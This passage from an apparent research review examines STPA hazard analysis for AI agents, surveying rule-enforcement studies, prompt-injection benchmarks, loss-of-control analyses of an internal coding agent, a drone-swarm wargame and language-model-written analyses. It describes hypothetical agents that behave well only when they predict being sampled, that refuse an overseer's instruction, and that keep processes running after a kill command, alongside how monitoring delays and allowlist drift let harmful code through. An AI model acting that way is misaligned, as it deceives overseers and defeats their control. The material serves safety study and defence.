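The clinic story involved no attacker, so tests of ordinary mistakes are at least as relevant to the calendar agent as tests of attacks. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline and shop under long written policies. The agents had the policies in their instructions with or without FORGE. When FORGE also enforced rules translated from the policies, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When FORGE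 refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct the mistake and continue. Gemini's success rate on the airline tasks fell slightly, however, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Running time rose by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

They also tested a rule about order, much like the calendar agent's sequence monitor. Five cooperating agents assessed the side effects of medicines, and an agent had to get a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised reads in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered correctly in all 15 trials. The blocked calls and retries increased the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

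In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a small language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. They tested it on a simulated household robot given dangerous instructions, including one to pour water onto a laptop. One rule stops any pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

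The results were less clear-cut for an agent that writes code. Across 25 kinds of risk, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with leaving out two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel vulnerability, a flaw that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless. Code, like shell commands, is hard to cover with a short condition.

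### Enforcing a constraint and choosing it

All of these tests measure whether a given constraint holds and what it costs. They do not test whether STPA, or any other method, would have chosen the right constraints. Doshi and colleagues did derive their rules from a shortened STPA, but have tested them only in Alloy. The rules in the measured studies came from elsewhere:

| Study | Source of the rules |
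|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | General policies, with an "untrusted" label on every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets |
| Palumbo and colleagues | The FIDES policy, their own rules about where an action's arguments came from, and written policies such as the airline's |
| Shi and colleagues | A language model, working from the user's request and the tool results |
| Wang and colleagues | The researchers, working mostly from the datasets' descriptions of each risk |

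Costa and colleagues chose their labels to get a clear baseline, which is fair for testing a mechanism, but those labels identified in advance where the attacks would come from. The developers of a real calendar agent have no list of the fields an attacker will use, and finding those fields is part of an STPA.

Their count of zero also depends on the policy. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, which the researchers inspected and excluded. Their grounds for excluding cases include that the policy permitted the action, as with Slack messages that contain no links and reveal nothing confidential. By that standard, a perfectly enforced policy can't fail, even if it is a bad policy. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee has the same limit, because FORGE will permit any unsafe action that the policy permits. *SPA* makes a similar point about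 systems with a separate policy for each tool, whose guarantees hold only if every policy is correct and complete.

Results changed visibly when researchers varied the rules but kept the same enforcement mechanism. Most of the attacks that got past *Progent* on ASB used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, so the model had put them on the permitted list. Handwritten rules reduced the share of successful attacks to zero. Wang and colleagues had o1 write rules for the household robot, and its rule about spills banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. *AgentSpec* can enforce that rule as reliably as the rule that lists houseplants.

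A fair test of STPA would therefore keep the mechanism fixed and change only the source of the rules. One team could use STPA to write constraints for an agent, another could write them from a catalogue of known attacks, and a third could score both sets on failures that neither of the first two teams had seen. For the calendar agent, both sets would probably block private details in emails. It would be more informative to check whether they also cover the event description, which Bob can read without receiving any email, and the attendee who is never told that a meeting has moved.

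## What analyses of agent systems on paper have found

Some of the evidence on whether STPA finds the right constraints comes from analyses on paper. Researchers apply the method to a description of an AI system and publish the hazards, unsafe commands and explanations they find, without building or testing anything. Most of these systems are much larger than a calendar agent and include the people who supervise the AI.

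### Adapting STPA to learned components

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, ran STPA on three machine-learning systems. The first was a linear regression in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a reinforcement-learning program in Canada that sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. The third was a text-to-image generator of the kind artists use for storyboards. None is an agent in the sense used here, though the insulin program comes close because it chooses doses without human approval.

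Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA but had to change what went into them, and they wrote up the changes as a guideline called PHASE. The losses they consider include patient privacy and artists' creativity as well as injury and death. They drew the system's boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers can control the data and the design but not what the model learns. They also stopped giving components fixed roles. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis alert, the alert controls the doctors, even though it is nominally advisory. By the same reasoning, a user who approves whatever the calendar agent proposes has little control over it.

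PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which a model's abilities or uses change after an update or retraining while the safeguards stay the same. This scenario gets less attention in ordinary STPA because the method was developed around systems with fixed capabilities.

Rismani and colleagues were able to consult people about the systems they analyzed. The lead author met two reinforcement-learning researchers every month for eight months. One of them was developing the insulin algorithms. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The later studies of agents relied on public documents or invented examples instead.

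### A coding agent inside an AI company

The most detailed of the agent studies is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues. They analyse a coding agent that a generic leading AI company uses on its own software. They based their description of the company on safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and on laws such as California's SB 53.

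They assume this company has good safeguards and examine what could still go wrong. Staff normally review the agents' code before it enters the shared codebase. Agents usually need a person's approval for any command that isn't on an allowlist. At least some agents run in sandboxes, and other models read the agents' logs and pass a small number of cases to human reviewers.

They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They list six losses: intellectual property, adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They concentrate on the losses of intellectual property and human control. Mylius (2025), an early application of STPA to an agent deployed inside a company, had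 focused on the loss of sensitive information.

All six losses fall on the developer. Carlucci and colleagues leave society's losses to a separate analysis because mixing the two levels would blur the system's boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but harm to outsiders counts only if it damages the developer's reputation, revenue or legal position.

The table below lists the eight hazards, with short names added for this report. The last column summarizes the constraint that applies once the system is in the hazardous state.

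| Hazard | State of the system | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The agent has permissions that its task doesn't need. | Revoke them before the agent uses them. |
| Unverified output | The agent's work has gone into use without an effective independent check. | Flag it and stop it spreading until somebody has checked it. |
| Filtered feedback | Humans see critical monitoring data only after automated filtering. | Give them the unfiltered data. |
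| Outgrown safeguards | The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy. | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. |
| Untested task | The agent is working on a problem beyond the range that the company has validated. | Stop the task or supervise it more closely. |
| Outpaced oversight | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. | Slow the agent down or hold back its output. |
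| Compromised evaluation | The agent has influenced the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it. | Quarantine them and rebuild them from independent sources. |
| No safe shutdown | Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. | Restore the ability to shut down before the agent continues. |

Each hazard has two more constraints, one to prevent it and one to recover after a loss, which makes 24 in all. After a loss from outpaced oversight, for example, the company must halt the agent, audit what it did while oversight was inadequate, repair the harm and change the design before restarting it. The calendar agent's analysis had no recovery constraints.

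Some of these constraints are still far from being checkable by a program. The constraint meant to stop the AI system from outpacing its overseers requires their latency to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a delay with a speed. An enforceable version might prevent any code change from taking effect until the monitor has returned a verdict on it.

### Unsafe commands by people

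The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team can kill a running instance of the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. A software engineer can kill the instance, send it chat commands and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs shell commands.

Only six of the 22 UCAs identified for these seven control actions are things the agent does or fails to do. The other 16 concern its human supervisors. For example, an engineer might leave the agent with permissions its task doesn't need, or a safety team might replace good output. An analysis that covered only the agent's tool calls would have missed all 16.

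The shell has only two entries. The agent may run commands beyond its task, or fail to run commands the task requires. These entries are very coarse, and a program couldn't enforce a constraint on the first until somebody defined the task's limits.

Some of the links from UCAs to hazards are also weak. Carlucci and colleagues link killing an instance that is working normally to the hazards of outgrown safeguards and untested tasks, but stopping a healthy agent causes neither. Their own loss scenarios give a better reason why this is unsafe: the kill command can interrupt an operation halfway and leave the system corrupted. None of the eight hazards covers a corrupted codebase. Leveson and Thomas's rule is that a UCA without a matching hazard usually means the list is missing one, so a ninth hazard should probably be added.

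For the fourth step, a language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, using Thomas's four classes. These were too specific to be useful, so a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general patterns. In one, each supervisor assumes that someone else is handling the problem. In another, an engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent still has a login token issued before the change. The agent may also have started other processes that keep running after the kill command. Carlucci and colleagues report that they verified the scenarios independently. They warn, however, that the model may have skewed which scenarios came up, so the patterns are candidates and not a complete list.

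### A correct command that comes too late

In one of the 22 UCAs, the safety team kills the instance only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger and chosen the right command, but acted too late because approval was slow or the warning sat in a queue.

The delay is realistic. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI post about a monitor that covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and takes about 30 minutes to review it. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their monitoring happens after a session ends. Suppose an agent finishes a session at 10:00, a reviewer approves its code at 10:10, and the code is running in production by 10:15. When the monitor's warning arrives at 10:30, the safety team can kill the agent instance immediately, but the harmful code is already running in production.

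This safeguard could easily pass an ordinary test, in which a tester plants a suspicious session, waits for the alert and confirms that the kill command works. A useful test would instead check whether the planted code reached production before anyone stopped it.

One remedy is to hold back the agent's code until the monitor has finished checking it. The delay slows development but no longer lets harmful code through, provided the monitor recognises it. People can't check everything at this speed, since Anthropic's published figure is roughly thirty case summaries reviewed per week. Another model would have to approve most of the code, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that a model reviewing a similar model's work may share its blind spots.

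The 30-minute delay was already public before the STPA analysis, which was useful because it compared the delay with the speed at which code gets merged. The published table links the late kill command to excess permissions, unverified output and outgrown safeguards, but not to outpaced oversight, the hazard it fits best. A company that used the table to look up every threat to timely oversight would miss the late kill command.

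### An allowlist with no named author

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA with two companion methods. In one, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check an early description of how a system is meant to work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the public sources and turned it into a 21-row table of who controls what.

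Four rows have no named controller because the public record doesn't identify who maintains the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who can pause or restrict the model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. It does identify a senior safety officer who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but no counterpart with the authority to restrict deployment.

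Public documents describe allowlists, sandboxes, access controls and automated tests of security-relevant code, but they don't identify who writes the rules that each of these enforces. This is the most important gap for security constraints. If no one is responsible for an allowlist as a whole, its changes over a year are likely to go unnoticed.

Suppose an engineer is tired of approving the same installation command and adds it to the list of commands the agent can run without approval. A month later, a colleague adds a deployment script. Each exception is reasonable, but the agent can now install outside software and put it into production without asking anyone. Code reviewers won't catch this because they look at one change at a time.

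The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) suggested how such drift could spread. It examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident when nothing has failed. The same pressures, such as deadlines, too many alerts and growing trust in the agent, tend to loosen permissions, monitoring and code review all at once, so safeguards that should back each other up weaken together. FRAM also pointed to three other dangers:

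- A new model can arrive overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by the agent can gradually become the standard for judging its later work.
- A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may end up checking the code against the explanation, without judging the code independently.

The coverage check described earlier would also miss this kind of drift. It reopens the hazards when the list of tools or a tool's definition changes, but adding a command to an allowlist changes neither. A team could fix this by applying the same rule to the allowlist, so that each new exception sends the affected hazards back to a named owner. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the volume of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers. They would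 publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

These findings are about public documents. A company may well have someone in charge of its allowlist without saying so publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that drift is happening anywhere. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, which Carlucci and colleagues couldn't do. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it is of little use against an agent that does.

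### The overseer as controller

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, model a human overseer, rather than the AI, as the controller. The AI is part of the process that the overseer is trying to control. The unsafe control actions therefore concern the overseer's commands, such as updating the AI or shutting it down. This analysis is useful for studying supervision, but it doesn't produce constraints on individual tool calls.

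Their main product is a table of prompts for STPA's fourth step. Each row connects a way of losing control to a characteristic of AI. For example, one row describes an AI that has its own goals and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with them. An analyst checks which rows could apply to the system being analyzed.

The demonstration uses a hypothetical agent that reads suspects' chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

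In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample, and it follows their instructions only for those. The samples look fine, so the overseers leave the agent running and it misses a real plot. The feedback is false, and more sampling by the same method wouldn't help. The overseers' other check, which uses threats reported elsewhere, is more robust because those reports don't depend on the agent's behaviour, although there may be very few of them.

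In another scenario, the overseer tells the agent to flag every chat containing a particular term. The agent predicts that this would overwhelm the intelligence officers with false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The overseer notices the missing flags and forces the change through, making the officers more likely to overlook a real threat. The overseer needs feedback on how many flags the officers can handle, because requiring the agent to obey wouldn't by itself prevent this loss.

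The example has gaps that a second analyst might have caught. Its only listed loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The scenario table includes people harmed by false alarms, but no loss or hazard covers them. One of the UCAs is that the overseer "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into service. Under the rules in the *STPA Handbook*, a UCA should give the actual circumstances, so this one should be that the overseer reinstates an agent that still misses threats.

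Barrett and colleagues report that their framework was straightforward to apply, but they wrote the table and invented the case themselves, so this is weak evidence that others would find it easy or useful. The framework covers only a simple control loop during operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and malicious people, both of which matter a great deal for agents that call tools.

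### Safe systems around unsafe agents

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) make a general argument for this kind of analysis. Safety engineers have long accepted that people will make mistakes, so they design systems to prevent mistakes, detect them or limit the damage. Bellay and colleagues want developers to treat AI agents the same way. Training a model to behave better is like retraining an employee after an accident. It can help, but the system around the agent needs attention too.

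A list from aircraft maintenance of twelve causes of human error supports the comparison, with each cause matched to a weakness in agents. Fatigue corresponds to a task that needs more context than the model can process, and pressure corresponds to a model that puts speed ahead of accuracy.

They also describe problems more specific to agents. Small changes in wording can greatly change an agent's behaviour. An agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then keep rephrasing it to itself until one version seems acceptable. It may also carry out a series of harmless-looking steps that together amount to a cyberattack.

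Several of their remedies resemble the mechanisms used for the calendar agent, including narrow interfaces that limit what an agent can request and restricted languages that let other software check its inputs and outputs. Other proposals rely on models, such as a critic agent that looks for dangerous plans or a step in which the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. These have the same weakness as a model-based judge.

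A system can be safer than its least reliable part, as in aviation, but this depends on its safeguards failing at different times. Two tired pilots may still notice different things, while two copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason. The correlated drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe would also make human safeguards weaken together. The comparison with human error therefore supports adding checks that work differently from the agent much more than it supports adding another model.

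Bellay and colleagues don't test any of this. Their paper was published in a conference track for speculative ideas, and STAMP and STPA appear only in its keywords.

### How much a paper analysis can establish

Researchers can count how many attacks succeed in a benchmark like AgentDojo, but they can't say what share of an AI company's hazards Carlucci and colleagues found, because no complete list of those hazards exists. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique they know of, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list.

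The results also depend on the analyst, who decides what counts as a loss, where the system ends and which parts are controllers. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both loss-of-control studies, yet the AI is a controller in one and part of the controlled process in the other. The studies analyze different systems, but the contrast still illustrates how much freedom an analyst has. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards.

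They reply that this is normal for qualitative safety methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to audit without eliminating them. The reply is somewhat persuasive because they published every link from UCA to hazard. Unlike with a list of risks from a brainstorming session, a reader can see that the late kill command isn't linked to outpaced oversight and can argue about where it belongs.

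An audit of the document can only show whether the reasoning is coherent, not whether a real company has someone responsible for its allowlist. It is also much better at revealing a faulty link in the reasoning than a hazard nobody thought of. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. This would catch more omissions, and experiments with separate teams can measure how much the lists differ.

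None of these studies measures STPA against a rival method on the same system. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees, FMEA and several other techniques by argument. They applied STECA and FRAM to the same company as complements to STPA, but didn't count which findings were unique to each method. They also claim that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is plausible for findings such as a policy that nobody owns, which isn't a property of the model. It is less obvious for the agent's own errors, such as writing vulnerable code, which a test of the model could well reveal.

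Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards, because estimating likelihood and severity would need data that only the companies have. This leaves a developer with 22 unsafe control actions and no order in which to tackle them. A company could still check some findings quickly. For example, its engineers can look up whether code can go live before the monitor has reported on it, and ask who last reviewed the whole allowlist.

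## What experiments show: a wargame and machine-written analyses

When two teams analyse the same system separately, comparing their lists can show what each overlooked. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes such an exercise from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. One team defended an imaginary system run by an AI agent, and the other planned attacks on it.

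### A wargame with a drone swarm

The system watches the perimeter of a military base. A human operator tells the agent what he wants, and the agent sends mission commands to a swarm of drones through a tool server. A computer vision model reports what the drones' sensors pick up, and the operator gets status reports and alerts. The control structure is much like the calendar agent's.

The defenders knew the design and applied STPA-Sec to it. The attackers hadn't seen it, so they used a modified form of the method. They chose the losses they wanted to cause, worked out what any system with this purpose would have to do, and looked for contexts in which each of those functions would be unsafe. They prioritized attacks that would work against many possible designs and noted what they would need to find out beforehand.

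| Stage | How the two teams' results compared |
|---|---|
| Losses | Both teams listed the same four. |
| Hazards | The defenders covered five of the attackers' six. |
| Functions | All five functions that the attackers inferred existed in the real design. |
| Attacks | The defenders had anticipated 10 of the attackers' 21. |

The defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. They had listed drones flying too close to other objects, which could result from a loss of control, but an uncontrollable drone might also fly away. Of the 21 attacks, 20 were relevant to the system and 10 succeeded at least in part.

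The two teams agreed closely about losses, hazards and functions, but much less about attacks. This would make sense if the first steps of STPA depend mostly on a system's purpose, while the fourth depends on how many ways the analysts can imagine it going wrong. It is another reason to prefer constraints that hold whatever the cause, such as requiring a program to fill in the calendar agent's notices.

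But this kind of defence doesn't work against some hazards. Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks that lead to the same UCA, in which a drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present. A program that checks tool calls can't help much if the agent never learns that anybody is there. The defenders had a working countermeasure to one attack and none to another. They had considered countermeasures to the third, but only a practical test could show whether these would work.

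### How much one exercise can show

Nobody flew a drone or carried out an attack, so an attack counted as successful if it seemed likely to get past the defenders' countermeasures. Walsh and colleagues don't report who decided this, how many people were on each team or how long they had. They also don't report how many of the successful attacks the defenders had anticipated, which would show whether anticipating an attack helped to stop it.

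The sample is also small. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that such a defence anticipates would run from about 26% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because one team thought of all the attacks.

The most serious gap is that no other team defended the same system without STPA-Sec. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but we don't know how many of the 21 a team with a checklist of known attacks would have anticipated. Both teams also used versions of the same method, so the exercise can't reveal a hazard that the method leads everyone to overlook.

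The wargame is better evidence for two narrower points. First, a competent STPA-Sec analysis can miss about half of what a second team finds, as one did here. Second, keeping a design secret protects it less than developers may hope, since the attackers inferred the system's functions from its purpose. Similarly, an outsider who knows only that an agent reschedules meetings can work out that it must read events, change them and notify people.

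Walsh and colleagues also suggest that the method kept the attackers from concentrating on the language model alone, a habit that researchers at their institute had earlier criticised in people who test generative AI. That fits the finding that nearly all the attacks were relevant. For a developer, the most practical use of such an exercise is probably to sort the countermeasures into those that clearly work, those that are missing and those that need testing.

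### STPA beside older methods

Studies of conventional systems have compared STPA with other methods. In a controlled experiment from 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock car brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but it took them longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

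In a 2019 case study, Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results. This result is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's report that STPA found many more scenarios in every comparison, and at lower cost.

Neither study is conclusive, and neither involved an AI agent. Students may be slow with STPA because they are new to it, and a count of requirements doesn't show which ones would have prevented an accident. One car system is also too little evidence for a general conclusion. Still, both studies suggest that the advantage of STPA is smaller, or at least takes more work to gain, than its developers claim.

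### How many unsafe control actions a model writes

If STPA takes people a long time, a team that adds a tool every week will want to automate it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues think that STPA's systematic steps suit language models better than the steps of other hazard analyses do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Samuel Tetteh and three colleagues, has the widest set of experiments on using language models for STPA. Their tool makes a model fill in a slot for every type of UCA.

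They first ran the tool on three conventional systems: a car's emergency braking, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The number of UCAs depended heavily on the model, averaging 45 per system for GPT-4o, 63 for Llama 3.3, 91 for DeepSeek V3, 101 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the runs with four of the models changed the counts fairly little, so the differences between models aren't mainly due to chance.

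The UCA counts, however, are less informative than they look. They evidently include all four slots for each control action, even those the model marked "not applicable", because counts for single runs are always multiples of four and GPT-4o's 45 UCAs came with only 35 constraints, although every UCA that applies gets one. The totals therefore vary only with the number of control actions each model put in its diagram, about 11 for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. A model can reach a high count by including commands that others missed or by splitting one command into four.

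This variation should be smaller for an agent, because the model can take the list of tools from the running agent instead of inventing it. The model could still list `update_event` as one control action or as two, moving an event and changing its attendees, and listing two would double the number of slots for that tool.

### Recovering principles that the prompt already contained

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. The model's instructions include the tool's 29 principles, 21 of which concern the analysis itself, such as covering all four types of UCA and not inventing safety standards. The other eight concern governance, such as logging every call to the model, recording the model's version and not exporting an analysis that has failed its checks. They tested how many of these eight appeared in the hazards, UCAs and constraints that the models wrote.

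Two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together recovered all eight, while two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered three. Tetteh and colleagues infer that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design, and that performance is limited by the model's ability rather than the wording of the principles.

This inference is weak because a model could score eight out of eight just by following its instructions. Seven of the eight governance principles specify which UCA to raise. One, for example, specifies a UCA about a run that nobody can reproduce because the tool didn't record its configuration.

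A run without any principles is therefore more informative. The weak pair did better without them, matching six of the eight and averaging 4.7 over three runs, compared with 3.0 with the full set. This is evidence that models can find such hazards unprompted, though the tool's description helped by mentioning parts such as its audit log. The paper reports no such run for the strong pair, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models derived the principles or repeated them.

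Other runs weaken the contrast between the pairs further:

| Models | Principles in the instructions? | Length of the system description | Governance principles matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pair | Yes | 227 words | 8 of 8 |
| Weak pair | Yes | 227 words | 3 of 8 |
| Weak pair | Yes | 490 words | 8 of 8 |
| Weak pair | No | 227 words | 6 of 8 |

The weak pair matched the strong pair when given the longer description, which added detail but no new components. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the score rises with the amount of text, and the strong pair also wrote much more, with 380 slots to the weak pair's 96. So the experiment doesn't show that model ability limits the result. A fuller description may help as much as a better model, which would be useful to a small team.

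The scoring is another weakness, because a program counted a principle as found if certain groups of keywords appeared in the models' output, without checking whether the UCA was correct. In one analysis of emergency braking, it counted the principle about exporting unchecked results because the text mentioned failures that "were reported" before a "release". In the weak pair's run with the full instructions, the keyword search found three of the eight principles, while GPT-4o, used as a judge instead, found none. GPT-4o's judgments aren't authoritative either, and the two methods agreed only moderately overall.

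Tetteh and colleagues argue that the keywords don't match just any long text, because the weak pair scored zero on all three conventional systems under the full principles. But Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 matches out of eight on the infusion pump, more than the weak pair found in the AI tool that the principles describe. Some of those matches may be legitimate, since a pump can keep an audit log too, but the scores don't separate AI tools from hardware as clearly as they claim.

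### A second tool and a result that vanished

Repeating the experiment on a second system came closer to the situation an agent's developers face. That system was a code-review assistant that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes, suggests patches and decides whether a change may be merged. Its description never mentioned audit logs, version pinning or prompt injection, but the strong pair still recovered all eight governance principles.

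The instructions again contained the principles, so this experiment is no better as a test of discovery. But it shows that the models could apply a general rule to a system that the rule doesn't mention. The principle was to treat the system description as untrusted, and the models derived from it a constraint that the assistant must treat every outside code change as data and never as instructions. A team could use this ability by giving a model the calendar agent's two hazards and asking how `share_calendar` might lead to each. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can find a hazard that nobody has listed, which is a different skill.

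To their credit, Tetteh and colleagues reported a result that went against them. An exploratory run had suggested that the tool matched all eight principles only when the instructions contained the complete set. When they repeated the comparison with the models' randomness turned down, the pattern disappeared, and the run with no principles scored highest. Two more repeats suggested that most of the differences were noise. A team that accepts a single run as its new hazard analysis could make the same mistake and never know.

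### A test of how the tool answers

In another experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests, each meant to provoke a particular fault, such as an invented safety standard, a missing type of UCA or excessive confidence. They ran each request three times under five sets of instructions and graded the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The mean score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with the 21 principles about the analysis, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004).

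A general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant made no difference, with a mean of 1.05. Adding the eight governance principles made no difference either, which is unsurprising because they mostly concern the software around the model, and a single question and answer doesn't test that software.

So specific instructions changed the answers and vague ones didn't, which is useful to know when writing a prompt. But the principles tell the model to state its confidence, admit what it may have missed and invent no standards, and although the requests were new, the answers were graded on much the same conduct. An analysis could score 2 for candour and still leave out the attendee whom the user removed from the meeting. The paper also doesn't name the model or say who graded its answers.

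### What people found when they graded the output

Someone who understands the system has to judge whether a machine-written UCA is right. Tetteh and colleagues had no safety engineers score their results, and they call such scoring the most important validation still missing.

In a related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts fill in a worksheet of deviations from a plant's intended operation and the safeguards against each. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process* compared worksheets from four language models with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated were valid. A text can share most of its vocabulary with a good analysis and still be mostly wrong, and a keyword search would not detect the errors.

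The earliest trials of ChatGPT for STPA found similar problems. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT*, tried it on emergency braking and on a system for managing electricity demand. They judged ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought that with a careful division of work it might outperform human experts. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a talk at an MIT workshop, the speaker uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The reply included a claim to have followed the handbook, but it listed "Thermal Control System Malfunction" as a hazard, although under the handbook's rules a hazard shouldn't name a broken component.

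Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half the UCAs that GPT-4 wrote. Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o. They gave it the losses, the hazards, several example UCAs and a picture of the control structure for the handbook's wheel brakes, and asked for 50 more UCAs. People familiar with STPA graded them:

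| Grade | UCAs | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

With a sample of 50, a success rate of 78% is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 88%. The brake example also comes from the handbook, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o would not have that advantage when analyzing a company's private calendar agent.

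The near-perfect score for loss scenarios is hard to believe. By mistake or design, the prompt's list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The analysis was of an airliner's brakes, but the graders marked all 22 correct and useful, including one in which a communication error keeps a satellite from collecting scientific data. Another scenario was that a wing fails structurally and the aircraft loses its integrity, which is true, but engineers adopted STPA to look beyond such component failures. The grades for UCAs are probably more trustworthy, because each UCA had to name a command from the diagram.

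Models also have trouble keeping an analysis coherent. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves. Both produced plenty of material quickly, but neither reasoned about the system as a whole or built properly on its own earlier answers. This is a serious defect in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

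Newer models may have overcome some of this. The graded UCAs came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the models developers use now. The most recent evidence, from a related task, is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly but were poor at assigning the risk category that the industry's safety standard requires. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1, with every category weighted equally.

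Wu and colleagues traced many of the bad descriptions to the model leaving out a circumstance that made the situation dangerous. Choosing which circumstances to include was also the hard part of the context table for `send_email`. In the risk ratings, the models often misjudged whether a driver could still control the car. For the calendar agent, the equivalent question is whether anybody would notice a wrong meeting time soon enough to phone Bob, which depends more on the people in the office than on the tool.

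All these grades also leave omissions uncounted. An expert who marks 50 UCAs learns how many are wrong, but not whether any are missing. Omissions matter more for safety because deleting a wrong UCA is easier than thinking of a missing one.

### Whether a draft helps the reviewer

Siddique argues that having a person check a model's unreliable output, the usual remedy, can lead to a worse analysis than if the person had worked alone. The draft's categories make it harder to think of hazards that don't fit them. Checking the draft takes time that the reviewer could have spent looking for hazards it missed. Reviewers who do find a new hazard may doubt it because it isn't in the draft. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

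Siddique treats these effects as multiplying one another. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that could matter. Suppose a person working alone would find 70% of the important hazards and a model 50%, and that the person's omissions are unrelated to the model's. If they work separately and pool their lists, they find

1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 85%.

Now suppose the person reads the model's draft first, and the first three effects each cut the person's own search by a fifth. The person then finds 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 36%, and the combined list covers

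1 − (0.64 × 0.5) = 68%,

which is slightly less than the person would have found without the model. With milder effects, the draft would help.

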